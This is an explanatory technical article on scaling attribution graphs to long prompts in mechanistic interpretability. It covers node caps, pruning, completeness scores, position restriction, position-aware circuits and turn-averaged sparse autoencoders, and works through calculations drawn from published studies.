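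A feature's estimated influence can only rise, because exploring another feature adds paths and removes none. The program therefore underestimates features that work through many intermediate steps. If an early-layer feature feeds a hundred middle-layer features, its estimate includes the paths through each one only after the program explores it. Large batches make this worse because the program picks the whole batch from one set of estimates. With batches of 256, it would reach 7,500 features after about 30 batches. Smaller batches would allow more frequent updates but use a GPU less efficiently.

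A program can also bound the error in its estimates. Suppose the random walk from the logit has a 30% chance of reaching an unexplored feature. Only those walks can add to another node's influence, so no node's true influence can be more than 0.3 above its estimate. The program could stop when this chance falls below a chosen level instead of after a fixed number of features, so a long prompt would get more passes if it needed them.

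The library by Hanna and colleagues instead uses the fixed node cap described earlier, which is 7,500 features by default. In the 17-layer example, the cap covers 37.5% of the active features at 200 tokens, 7.5% at 1,000 and 0.75% at 10,000.

With the cap, a 1,000-token prompt takes about six times as much computation as a 200-token prompt, compared with 30 times for the full graph. But the savings in computation and memory come from explaining a smaller share of the features. To keep that share constant, the cap would have to rise in proportion to prompt length, and computation would again grow at least quadratically.

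Some researchers also limit prompt length. *CodeCircuit* caps its graphs at 8,192 feature nodes and skips prompts longer than 550 characters. At about four characters per token, the longest prompts would have around 140 tokens. With 156 active features per position, the cap would cover a little over a third of the features in a prompt of that length.

*DifFRACT* (2026) applies a similar procedure to FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text. The part of the model that handles the image has 1,024 token positions. Tracing only the direct sources of one feature in layer 15 would take on the order of 10,000 backward passes. The program therefore starts from the chosen feature and repeatedly expands the most influential node until it reaches a limit on expanded features. The raw graphs typically still have about 10,000 nodes, because the limit doesn't cover other nodes, including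 the input node and error nodes that each position can have.

### Pruning a finished graph

Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph in two steps. First, they keep the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of total influence. Then they recalculate influence in the smaller graph and score each edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence, or by the target's probability if it is a logit. They keep the highest-scoring edges that together account for 98% of the total score.

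This pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Removing nine-tenths of the nodes alone would leave about one edge in 100, so the edge threshold must remove roughly four-fifths of those. Together, most of the edges between important nodes therefore carry only about 2% of the influence. At one edge in 500, the 200-token example would keep about 190,000 of its 95 million possible edges. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the exact reductions are sensitive to prompt length.

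They set the thresholds by hand to keep the graphs readable, and call the choice arbitrary. The example in Hanna and colleagues' paper uses an edge threshold of 0.95, while the default in version 0.5.0 of the library is 0.98.

Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of the node threshold on one short prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model continues with "SG". Completeness measures how much of the graph's influence the remaining nodes explain.

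| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but reduces completeness by 0.12, so each node removed reduces completeness by about ten times as much on average. A graph of 27 nodes would fit on one page, but over 40% of the input to its nodes would be missing.

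### Completeness and replacement scores

Completeness is the share of a node's incoming edges that comes from features and embeddings instead of error nodes, averaged over all nodes with more weight given to influential ones. The replacement score is stricter because it is the share of influence that travels from an embedding to the logit through features alone. A path that starts at an error node does not count, however many features it then passes through.

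In the five-node example, the replacement score is the embedding's influence, 0.86. The error node supplies 0.14 of the 2.3 total units of influence across all edges, so completeness is 1 − 0.14/2.3 = 0.94.

Ameisen and colleagues count deleted nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph. A node threshold of 0.8 would remove F2 from the example, because E and F1 account for 68% of the total influence and adding F2 would raise this to 94%. The only remaining path from the embedding runs through F1 and contributes 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so the replacement score falls from 0.86 to 0.32. Completeness falls to 0.51.

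The difference between the two scores depends on how long the paths are. From the definitions,

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{replacement}}{S}$$

where $S$ is the average number of steps in the random walk. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report completeness of 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with per-layer ones. The replacement scores differ much more, at 0.61 and 0.37. By the formula, the walk takes about 2 steps in the cross-layer graph and about 2.9 in the per-layer graph. The per-layer transcoders leave almost the same share of each node's input unexplained, but the longer paths have more chances to run into an error.

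For a long prompt, a low score could mean that the transcoder reconstructs the model badly or that the cap left many features unexplored. A better transcoder would help in the first case, and more backward passes would help in the second. *DifFRACT* keeps separate nodes for the two kinds of error, so a reader can tell which is larger.

### Testing influence against ablation

Influence is calculated on the frozen local replacement model, so researchers need to check whether it predicts anything about the original model. In the 20-prompt ablation experiment mentioned earlier, influence was the best predictor of changes in the model's output, followed by a feature's direct edge to the logit and then by its activation.

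Ameisen and colleagues also tested how features affect one another, again on 20 prompts. They ablated each feature and compared the relative change in each later feature's activation with the influence the graph assigned to that pair. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of values, was 0.72. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or the reverse.

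Some of this agreement is expected because the researchers held attention patterns fixed, as the graph does. Under that condition, an experiment is almost bound to confirm a direct effect between two features. A better test is whether the graph predicts what happens after the affected features have affected others. In separate experiments, Ameisen and colleagues found that one layer later, changes in the local replacement model pointed in much the same direction as changes in the original model, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The agreement got worse with each further layer.

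The correlations are averages over the 20 prompts, so they do not show whether influence becomes a worse predictor as prompts get longer. The experiment also removed features one at a time, so it cannot show the effect of discarding thousands together.

### Effects that cancel out

Ranking edges by absolute value keeps the negative ones but ignores how positive and negative edges cancel. Suppose a feature receives 10 from source P, −9 from source Q and 1 from source S, for a total of 2. P gets 50% of the influence, Q 45% and S 5%, but removing P and Q together lowers the total from 2 to 1, the same as removing S alone. An adaptive program would explore P and Q, and perhaps many of their sources, before S.

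Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative. P would then get 91% and S 9%, but the graph would not show why the total is 2 instead of 11.

Effects can also cancel across whole paths. A feature may raise the logit through one intermediate feature and lower it by the same amount through another. Its influence score counts both paths in full, although removing the feature might change nothing. Influence therefore measures how involved a node is rather than the net effect that ablation measures.

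Positive and negative edges can cancel more in longer prompts because each target has more sources. In the 17-layer example, the average feature receives about 490 feature edges at 20 tokens and 24,000 at 1,000 tokens. If the edges were equally strong and had random signs, their net total would typically be about 1/22 of the sum of their absolute values for the short prompt and 1/155 for the long one. Real edges differ in strength and their signs aren't random, so the effect could be much smaller.

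Adding up signed effects causes the opposite problem, because a feature that helps at one position and hurts at another could have a total near zero and never enter the graph. *DifFRACT* therefore chooses which nodes to expand before it combines each feature's signed contributions from all positions. Such cancellation did not appear to be the main limitation on the targets that the paper analyses.

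### Many small contributions

Ranking works best when a few nodes account for most of the model's behaviour. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) tested how much of that behaviour a small set of features can reproduce. They used cross-layer transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B and kept only a fixed number of active features per prompt, counting a feature separately at each position. They ranked the features by a form of attribution patching instead of influence.

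The table shows their results for indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink. Faithfulness measures what share of the model's preference for the right name the kept features recover. KL divergence measures how far the output is from the original model's and is zero when the two are identical.

| Features kept | KL divergence, Llama | Faithfulness, Llama | KL divergence, Gemma | Faithfulness, Gemma |
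|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.33 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

On sentences of perhaps 15 or 20 tokens, even 200 features recover only about half of the preference on average. Faithfulness also varies widely between prompts. For Gemma, its standard deviation is about 0.4 or more in every row.

How features were ranked made a large difference. With Llama, the 200 most active features did no better than the 50 with the highest attribution, which agrees with Ameisen and colleagues' finding that activation is a poor guide. Chen and colleagues also tried ranking features by the effect of changing each one separately. This worked well for 50 features but hardly improved with more, with Llama's KL divergence falling only from 1.26 at 50 features to 1.22 at 200. The researchers found that cross-layer transcoders are highly robust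 to changes in single features, so features that matter jointly can look unimportant when changed one at a time.

This somewhat weakens the case for influence, because Ameisen and colleagues validated influence against single-feature ablations. Even if a score perfectly predicted the effects of those ablations, using it to select several hundred features could still produce a poor set.

Chen and colleagues looked for features that matter in combination by pairing those near the cutoff with eight features they were already sure of keeping. If a pair's joint effect exceeded the sum of its separate effects, they moved the borderline feature up the ranking. On the name task, 50 features chosen this way matched the output about as well as 75 chosen by other methods. By 200 features, the advantage had almost disappeared. A method like this would probably help more in choosing nodes for a person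 to read than in setting a cap of several thousand.

The number of nodes a graph needs also depends on what the graph is meant to explain. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched backwards from the last token in ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each edge stood for a whole MLP or a single attention head moving information between two positions, not for a transcoder feature. At each step, they added the available edge that supplied the largest share of its target's input. They then ran each model with only the chosen edges on Wikipedia passages of about 40 words.

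About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token. Recovering 40% to 60% of the probability took about 1% of the edges, and recovering more than 60% took roughly 10%. For a 100-token input to a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, the full graph has about 5 million edges, so these percentages correspond to about 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 edges. The edges added later came mostly from late layers and increasingly from attention heads, and each changed the output only slightly.

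A cap high enough to explain the top token may therefore be far too low for a graph that covers ten candidate tokens. Kervadec and colleagues also found that more edges were needed when the model was more uncertain and for rare words, so two prompts of the same length may need different caps.

Some of the features a researcher wants to find have little influence. When Hanna and Ameisen studied the choice between "a" and "an", the features for the planned noun accounted for only a small proportion of the influence. Much of the rest probably came from features that raise the logits of both words by signalling that an article comes next. Yet setting the planning features to zero made models less likely to choose "an" correctly, and multiplying their activations by five made models that had failed to choose "an" much more likely to do so. Researchers can reduce this problem by tracing the difference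 between two logits rather than each logit, which the library by Hanna and colleagues supports. Features that raise both logits equally then largely cancel out.

*DifFRACT* reports evidence both for and against discarding weak nodes. In the graph for a feature that detects reflections, the researchers picked two features with about 1% of the direct effect of the strongest source. Suppressing them left all 85 test images unchanged. But when the researchers traced a blue feature for the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", they found a few red features 10 to 100 times weaker than the main sources. Amplifying red features like these turned the blue object red in 25% of images across 16 similar prompts, though it more often turned the surroundings red. The researchers think such features explain why the image model sometimes gives objects the wrong colours. Amplifying a feature shows what it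 can do but doesn't establish what it did in the original image. Even so, a strict threshold would have hidden this possible explanation.

Completeness would not reveal such a loss either, because it is calculated from the graph without running the model on the remaining nodes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a stricter way to prune, for a method that splits a model's weights into components instead of its activations. For the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the researchers look for the components that the model needs to predict "her". They require the prediction to survive adversarial sampling, in which the discarded components take values chosen to disrupt it. They also build graphs without this requirement, to show that a faithful account needs it.

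The main unknown for long prompts is how widely influence spreads across features as the text grows. At 1,000 tokens, the cap of 7,500 covers 7.5% of the features in the 17-layer example. If influence stays as concentrated as it is in short prompts, where a tenth of the nodes carries about 80% of it, the best choice of 7,500 features would capture between 60% and 80% of the influence. If every feature mattered equally, it would capture 7.5%. A document that mentions a person fifty times could be closer to the equal case, because the same feature counts as a separate node at each mention, and all fifty nodes might rank too low to explore. Testing this would require tracing texts of several lengths with several caps and running the model on the features that remain, which none of these studies reports doing.

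## Truncating the text and restricting token positions

A researcher can also shrink a graph by token position, on the guess that much of a long prompt has little to do with the next token. There are three ways to do this, with very different consequences:

- Truncation deletes the earlier text and runs the model on the rest. This changes the model's computation, and the graph describes the changed version.
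- Freezing a prefix keeps the whole text in the input but treats everything at the early positions as constant. The computation stays the same, and the graph leaves the early stretch unexplained.
- Restricting targets also keeps the whole text, but the program runs backward passes only from features at chosen positions. The edges into those features are exact. Features elsewhere appear only as sources, and the graph doesn't show what activated them.

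The choice arises only for text before the token of interest. Deleting later text has no effect, because the model attends only to earlier positions.

### Effects on the model's computation

Truncation changes attention among the remaining tokens. Softmax makes a head's weights sum to one, so the weight that went to deleted tokens moves to the others. Suppose a head gave a weight of 0.6 to the deleted text and 0.2 to a name in the remaining text. If its scores for the remaining tokens stay the same, the name's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and every path through that link becomes 2.5 times as strong. In practice the scores change too, because the vectors at the remaining positions no longer contain information from the deleted text.

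The cut may also put a different token in the first position, where many models produce abnormally large activations. Keeping the beginning-of-sequence token and deleting only text after it is safer.

Freezing a prefix avoids these changes. The program runs the model once on the whole text and stores the vectors that later positions read from the prefix through attention. Each backward pass stops when it reaches the prefix. Edges between features after the prefix keep their exact weights, because no route between two later positions passes through the prefix. The prefix's total contribution to a target equals the target's pre-activation minus the other incoming edges and any bias. This would suit a prompt with long standard instructions and a short question, if the researcher only wants to know how the model handles the question.

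Large effects can cancel out without showing up in the single total. Restricting targets avoids this by giving every early feature its own edge to each traced target, but each backward pass must then also cover the prefix.

### A 500-token example

The table compares the methods for a 500-token prompt, using the 17-layer example with 100 active features per token position. The researcher is interested in the last 50 positions. All figures are calculated.

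| | Full graph | Targets in last 50 positions only | First 450 positions frozen | First 450 tokens deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward passes for features | 50,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | About 5,000 |
| Pairs of positions | 125,250 | 23,775 | 1,275 | 1,275 |
| Possible feature-to-feature edges | 589 million | 112 million | 6 million | About 6 million |
| Matrix for those edges, 4 bytes per entry | 10 GB | 1 GB | 0.1 GB | About 0.1 GB |
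| Computation described | Original | Original | Original | Changed |

Restricting targets to the last 50 positions cuts the number of passes tenfold but leaves 19% of the position pairs, because late targets still receive edges from the whole text. A target at position $t$ can have sources at $t$ positions, so the number of pairs is the sum of the traced position numbers. For the last $w$ positions of an $n$-token prompt, this is

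$$\text{pairs} = wn - \frac{w(w-1)}{2}$$

or 25,000 − 1,225 = 23,775 in the example. With $w$ fixed, the number of pairs grows linearly with prompt length. At 1,000 tokens there would be 48,775 pairs, less than a tenth of the full 500,500. The number of passes would still be 5,000, but each would be twice as long.

Computation also falls tenfold if every pass covers all 500 positions. A program that already ends each pass at its target's position would save less, with projection work falling only to 19%, because late targets have the longest passes. With a frozen prefix, each pass covers 50 positions instead of 500, so the backward passes together take about 1% of the computation needed for those of the full graph.

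The 5,000 features at the last 50 positions would fit under circuit-tracer's default limit of 7,500, leaving room for 2,500 features from earlier positions. For version 0.5.0, Hanna and colleagues list command-line options for this limit and the pruning thresholds, but none for token positions.

### Lost chains of influence

Information in a text model only moves forward through the token positions, so a chain of influence that leaves the early positions never returns to them. A graph with targets restricted to the last 50 positions keeps the edge that crosses into those positions and every later edge in the chain, but it loses every edge that ends before them.

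Suppose a chain runs through features at positions 30, 120, 300 and 480. Only the edge from 300 to 480 remains. The features at 30 and 120 may have direct edges to other late targets. But if they act only through the feature at 300, their influence in the graph is zero and pruning removes them.

How much this matters depends on where the model carries out the intermediate steps. For example, a document might mention Dallas at position 30 and end with a question about the capital of the state. If features for Texas become active only near the end, the graph can show Dallas activating them and them making "Austin" more likely. If they are already active at position 30, the graph begins with the Texas features and doesn't show what activated them.

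As with a node cap, the share of random walks from the logit that end at untraced features is an upper bound on how much influence the graph can miss. The researcher can trace the early features where most of these walks end. Tracing a hundred of them would add only 2% to the 5,000 passes.

### Checking a truncated prompt

Truncation is harmless when the short text is itself the object of study, as with the evaluation samples that Ameisen and colleagues cut from longer documents. It needs a check when the researcher wants to draw conclusions about the full prompt:

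1. Run the model on both versions and compare the most likely next token.
2. Compare that token's probability, or the difference between its logit and that of its strongest rival.
3. Build a graph for the short version and pick out its key features. Then see whether the same features are active on the same tokens in the full version, with similar values.

On the full prompt, the check requires only one forward pass and the transcoders' encoders, with no backward passes. It can therefore be run on prompts that are too long for a full graph.

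An unchanged top prediction is weak evidence that the deleted text didn't matter. If the predicted token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, it may still rank first, but its odds have dropped from 9:1 to 1:1, so the deleted text must have supported the answer.

The model can assign the same probability to an answer after truncation but reach it through a different mechanism. For example, if the deleted text named Michael Jordan's sport, the model may still predict "basketball" with the same confidence, but by recalling the fact instead of copying it. Comparing features could reveal the difference, especially if the researcher also looks for features that are active only in the full version. A stronger test is to suppress a key feature in both versions and see whether the output changes in the same way, since a feature can be active without affecting the answer.

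A researcher could find a suitable cut by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, which takes about nine forward passes for a 500-token prompt. This can miss the shortest version that works, because a short text can pass the check when a longer one fails.

For graphs of neurons, *ADAG* measures the average share of input attribution that comes from the preceding $k$ tokens, excluding the beginning-of-sequence token. This could help in choosing where to start. A large share from nearby tokens would make a short window more promising, but the model would still need to be run on the shortened text to check that the behaviour still occurs.

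*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar concentration for circuits of larger model components. Across the five token positions it analyzed, 64–74% of attribution fell on the position where the model makes its prediction. This result supports tracing the end of a prompt first, but five positions are too few to show how much attribution would fall outside the last 50 tokens of a 500-token prompt.

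### How position-aware circuits separate edges

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on token positions. It covers methods for finding circuits, which are small subgraphs of a model that are enough to perform a task. The nodes are attention heads, MLPs, embeddings and logits instead of transcoder features, and each component has a separate node at every token position.

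Earlier automatic methods usually included an edge at every position or at none. Haklay and colleagues found that if a method sums an edge's scores across positions to decide whether to include it, positive and negative scores can cancel, and an edge with a small effect at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

To measure cancellation, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small in two ways, using sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink. One ranking added signed scores across positions, and the other added absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they applied the same ranking to different subsets of the data. A similar test for the other problem gave 17.5%, compared with 3.6%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used a different measure and found less severe cancellation, with 7–13% of the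 total absolute attribution lost when signed scores were added across positions.

The new method scores each edge separately at each position. For an edge between two components at the same position, it uses attribution patching with the gradient at the target's input. The patched values come from a counterfactual prompt, for example one with different names. The output to be explained, $M$, measures how strongly the model predicts the right answer, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

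Information moves between positions only through attention heads, so the researchers split each link between positions into a query, a key and a value edge. The value is the information that one position receives from the other. To score an edge, they replace the query, key or value vector with its counterfactual version, recalculate the head's output and multiply the change in output by the gradient of $M$ at that output. The recalculated output reflects any change in the attention pattern, which an ordinary attribution graph holds fixed.

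The table gives the average number of edges in the full computation graphs that the researchers searched. WinoBias tests for gender bias with sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them". A misplaced comma makes the printed figure for another task, Greater-Than, unusable.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Giving sentences, recipient named first | 593,000 | 25.7 million |
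| Giving sentences, recipient named second | 585,000 | 25.7 million |
| WinoBias, correct person named first | Not tested | 33.8 million |
| WinoBias, correct person named second | Not tested | 33.0 million |

These graphs grow differently from feature graphs. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives about 32,500 edges within each position and 432 for each pair of positions. At 16 tokens, the total is about 580,000, close to the reported averages. Only about a tenth of those edges join different positions, compared with about nine-tenths in a 20-token feature graph. This is because a feature can have a direct edge to almost any feature at a later position, while an edge between positions in the component graph stays within one head. Restricting positions would therefore remove different proportions of edges from the two kinds of graph.

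### Aligning sentences of different lengths

A circuit describes a task rather than one prompt, so Haklay and colleagues had to average scores over many sentences. Averaging by position number would mix unrelated words, because position 5 may hold a name in one sentence and a verb in another. They solved this with a schema, a list of labelled spans that every sentence shares. In sentences about how long something lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both belong to the subject span, although they have different numbers of tokens.

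The program first scores every edge between individual tokens. It then adds the scores of all edges that run from one span to another and averages the totals over the examples:

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

Here $D$ is the set of examples, $g_x(e')$ is the score of a token-level edge in example $x$, and $f_x(e)$ is the set of token-level edges that correspond to the span-level edge $e$. Positive and negative scores can still cancel within a span, so important tokens need spans of their own. The program builds the circuit backwards from the final logit by repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into the existing circuit.

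The researchers tried schemas written by people and by a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They sometimes also gave the language model a mask marking the tokens to which the output was most sensitive. To make the mask, they multiplied each token's embedding by the gradient of $M$ with respect to it, then applied a softmax to the magnitudes of the results. They marked every token whose softmax value exceeded $1/n$.

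The mask noticeably improved the schemas. In the Greater-Than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". Without the mask, Claude put all four digits of the first year in one span, but with it, Claude separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-written schema did.

All examples must have the same spans in the same order. Sentences that name the recipient first therefore need a different schema from those that name the recipient second, unless a single, coarser schema puts both names in one span. This requirement would seriously limit use on ordinary documents, which rarely share a fixed structure.

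### Circuit size and faithfulness

Haklay and colleagues used 500 examples to find each circuit and 500 others to test it. They ablated the edges outside the circuit and measured how often the final prediction matched the full model's. They also compared the strength of the preference $M$ with its value in the full model.

Position-aware circuits matched the full model with far fewer edges on all three tasks. The researchers show the trade-off as curves rather than a single ratio, but report "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges" on Greater-Than. Schemas that Claude wrote using the mask did about as well as human-written ones, and slightly better for Llama-3-8B on the giving sentences.

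The WinoBias results show a danger in choosing too small a circuit. On examples where Llama-3-8B gave the biased, wrong answer, some small circuits often gave the correct one, and the bias returned as the researchers added more edges. A small graph of such a prompt could therefore leave out the behaviour that a researcher wants to explain.

Only part of this evidence applies to feature graphs, which already count the same feature at two positions as separate nodes. Earlier circuit methods lacked this separation. The results support choosing nodes before summing their scores across positions, but they don't show how many features a faithful graph needs, because one attention head or MLP can combine the effects of many features.

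The experiments also don't directly support skipping positions in advance. The researchers scored all the edges before selecting a circuit, so the selection made the result smaller but didn't reduce the computation. Their prompts were single sentences or pairs of short sentences, and they averaged over hundreds of examples, whereas an attribution graph explains one prompt.

The mask might still help with choosing positions for a feature graph, since it takes only one backward pass to compute. But it measures the importance of the input token at each position, and a model may do important computation at a position whose token means little in itself. In the giving sentences, for example, earlier researchers found five positions sufficient for a faithful circuit, and one of them is the word right after the first mention of the giver.

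### Removing attention links from long texts

Few published tests appear to examine how truncating a prompt affects its feature graph. *CodeCircuit* skips prompts above its length limit instead of shortening them. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in a model's written reasoning to get compact graphs of individual sentences. These graphs cover only the selected tokens, so the selection needs testing before the graphs are used to represent the whole reasoning.

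There is better evidence on removing attention links while keeping all the text. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) divides a text into blocks of, for example, 32 tokens. For each block, it keeps each attention head's links to only the $k$ earlier blocks with the strongest attention scores. It finds these blocks by repeatedly narrowing the search, so its running time grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. A binary search then finds the smallest $k$ at which the model still produces the same two consecutive tokens.

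On reasoning texts of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method removed 97–99% of attention links. When Gemma 3 1B had to retrieve a fact hidden in a long text, the method could remove 90–96% of links. In a 1,000-token text with the fact in the middle, the model succeeded when each block kept links to six others and failed when each kept three. Comparing the two sets of links revealed two routes from the fact to the output.

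The method did worse on facts near the end of long texts, with failures above 8,000 tokens. Rosser and colleagues attribute this to keeping $k$ constant while the number of earlier blocks to select from grows through the text. A fixed limit on feature nodes could cause a similar problem, because it also covers a smaller share of the graph as the prompt grows.

Requiring two matching tokens is a weaker check than the one for truncation, because it doesn't compare probabilities or features. The method also covers only attention, not MLPs. A researcher could use its maps to choose which positions to trace in a feature graph, but would still have to test that choice.

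Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead retrain the model to use fewer links. They add a gate to each link that can set its weight to exactly zero, and penalise the number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss close to the original. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. The training texts were 64 tokens long for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo.

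Draye and colleagues then trained cross-layer transcoders for the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 and compared ten pruned graphs. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer links between positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of the attention effects behind an edge. Finding the links behind a graph's edges took minutes instead of hours because the program could skip every closed gate.

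This saving applies only to explaining how attention carried each edge, and building the graph still takes one backward pass per traced feature. In principle, exact zeros could also make it safe to skip some positions. If no sequence of open links leads from a position to the end of the prompt, features there cannot affect the prediction in the frozen model, so a program could leave out their rows without losing any path to the output. The graph would describe the retrained model, which may use different mechanisms from the original even though it predicts text almost as well.

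## Graphs that merge tokens into larger units

A graph can cover all of a long prompt if one node stands for many tokens. In a conversation, for example, a node might stand for a whole turn (one user message or one assistant reply). The number of nodes then depends on the number of turns rather than their length.

Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson tried this with a new kind of sparse autoencoder, which they introduced in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

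### Features that describe a whole turn

Unlike a transcoder, which imitates an MLP, a sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild the same vector it receives, here one from the residual stream. A per-token autoencoder encodes the vector at each position separately, so the number of active features grows with the text. A turn-averaged autoencoder encodes the mean of all the vectors in a turn:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

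Here $T$ is the set of token positions in the turn, $|T|$ is the number of positions, and $x_t$ is the residual stream vector at position $t$ in one layer. The mean has the same dimension as a single token's vector, however long the turn is, so the autoencoder describes any turn with the same number of features, about 128 in this work.

Averaging suits an autoencoder better than a transcoder. An MLP is nonlinear and processes each position separately, so the average of its inputs does not determine the average of its outputs. A transcoder that received only the average input would lack information it needs to imitate the MLP.

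The researchers also trained a nested autoencoder, which divides its dictionary into two halves. The whole dictionary learns to reconstruct the vector at each token, while the inner half also learns to reconstruct the turn's average vector. All three types of autoencoder had 32,768 features and used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a public collection of a million chatbot conversations.

Turn-averaged features tend to describe what a message does rather than the words in it. In one example, the assistant was asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 and wrongly answered 95. The strongest per-token features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature identified wrong answers to number puzzles.

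In a larger comparison, the researchers gave another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a list of feature descriptions and asked it to pick the matching text from ten. It succeeded 95% of the time with per-token features and 74% with turn-averaged ones. The per-token descriptions often mentioned particular words, which made the text easy to recognise. But when asked which list described a turn more completely, Sonnet chose the turn-averaged features 77% of the time.

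The preference for turn-averaged features depends partly on how the researchers prompted the judge, Sonnet. In a check against all the other feature lists, Sonnet chose the turn-averaged list 83% of the time when it wrote its whole answer. When the researchers supplied the start of the answer, the figure fell to 49%, no better than guessing. A text-similarity measure that needed no judge also favoured turn-averaged features, but only slightly.

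The features also seem to work on texts far longer than the turns used in training. The researchers treated a 30,023-token paper on drawing realistic grass as a single turn. The turn-averaged features identified its subject as computer graphics, while the strongest per-token features did not. For this paper, a per-token autoencoder produces about 3.8 million feature activations in one layer. However, the researchers chose this example and one other from about 50 documents, and they tested only the features, not a graph.

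### Edges between turns

For the graphs, the researchers trained autoencoders at layers 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each node is a feature active in one turn at one of these layers. The weight of an edge from source feature $A$ to target feature $B$ is

$$W_{A\to B} = \frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{t\in T_A} \alpha_{A,t}\,\big(\hat d_A\cdot g_t\big), \qquad g_t = \frac{1}{|T_B|}\sum_{s\in T_B}\left(\frac{\partial h_s^{(B)}}{\partial h_t^{(A)}}\right)^{\!\top}\hat d_B$$

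- $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the token positions in the source's turn and the target's turn.
- $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the source's activation at token $t$. For a turn-averaged feature, it is the same at every token.
- $\hat d_A$ and $\hat d_B$ are the directions of the two features, as vectors of length 1.
- $h_t^{(A)}$ and $h_s^{(B)}$ are the residual stream vectors at the source's layer and the target's layer.
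- $g_t$ is the gradient at source token $t$. It measures how a small change there would affect the target's pre-activation, averaged over the target's turn.

For example, suppose a source turn has four tokens and the values of $\hat d_A \cdot g_t$ are 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0.2. A turn-averaged feature with activation 8 has an edge of 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, where 0.2 is the mean of the four values. A per-token feature with activation 8 on only the first token has an edge of 8 × 0.5/4 = 1.0. If it were active only on the third token, its edge would be zero.

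The two divisions keep edge weights from growing just because a turn is long, but they also mean that one decisive word in a 1,000-token message contributes only a thousandth of its effect to the edge.

The same formula works for per-token and nested features, with $\alpha_{A,t}$ varying from token to token. The researchers could therefore build turn-level graphs from all three types of autoencoder and compare them.

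These edges are less exact than those in a transcoder graph. No transcoder replaces the MLPs between the chosen layers, so the derivative passes through the MLPs themselves and describes only how they respond to small changes. The formula as written also includes every route between the two layers, so an edge from layer 6 to layer 16 would count the effects of the layer 11 features a second time unless the software blocks routes through them.

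### How much smaller the graphs are

If each turn or token has $k$ features at each of $L$ layers, a turn-level graph has $TLk$ feature nodes for $T$ turns and a token-level graph has $NLk$ for $N$ tokens. The researchers give the example of a conversation with 10 turns and 250 tokens. With four layers and 128 features per turn or token at each layer, the turn-level graph has about 5,000 feature nodes and the token-level graph has 128,000.

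The number of edges falls much more. The table uses the earlier formula for possible edges, with turns in place of token positions for the turn-level graphs.

| Conversation | Nodes, token level | Nodes, turn level | Possible edges, token level | Possible edges, turn level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns, 250 tokens in total | 128,000 | 5,120 | 3.1 billion | 5.4 million |
| 10 turns, 2,000 tokens in total | 1.02 million | 5,120 | 197 billion | 5.4 million |
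| 80 turns, 2,000 tokens in total | 1.02 million | 40,960 | 197 billion | 319 million |

The turn-level graph grows with the number of turns, not their length, and the number of possible edges still grows with the square of the number of turns.

The researchers built a 14-turn graph with 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges, which is consistent with this calculation. Multiplying 14 turns, four layers and 128 features gives 7,168 feature nodes. One error node for each turn and layer, one embedding for each turn and a single logit would account for the other 71. The formula gives 10.3 million edges between features. At 4 bytes per entry, a full adjacency matrix for this graph would take only 0.2 GB.

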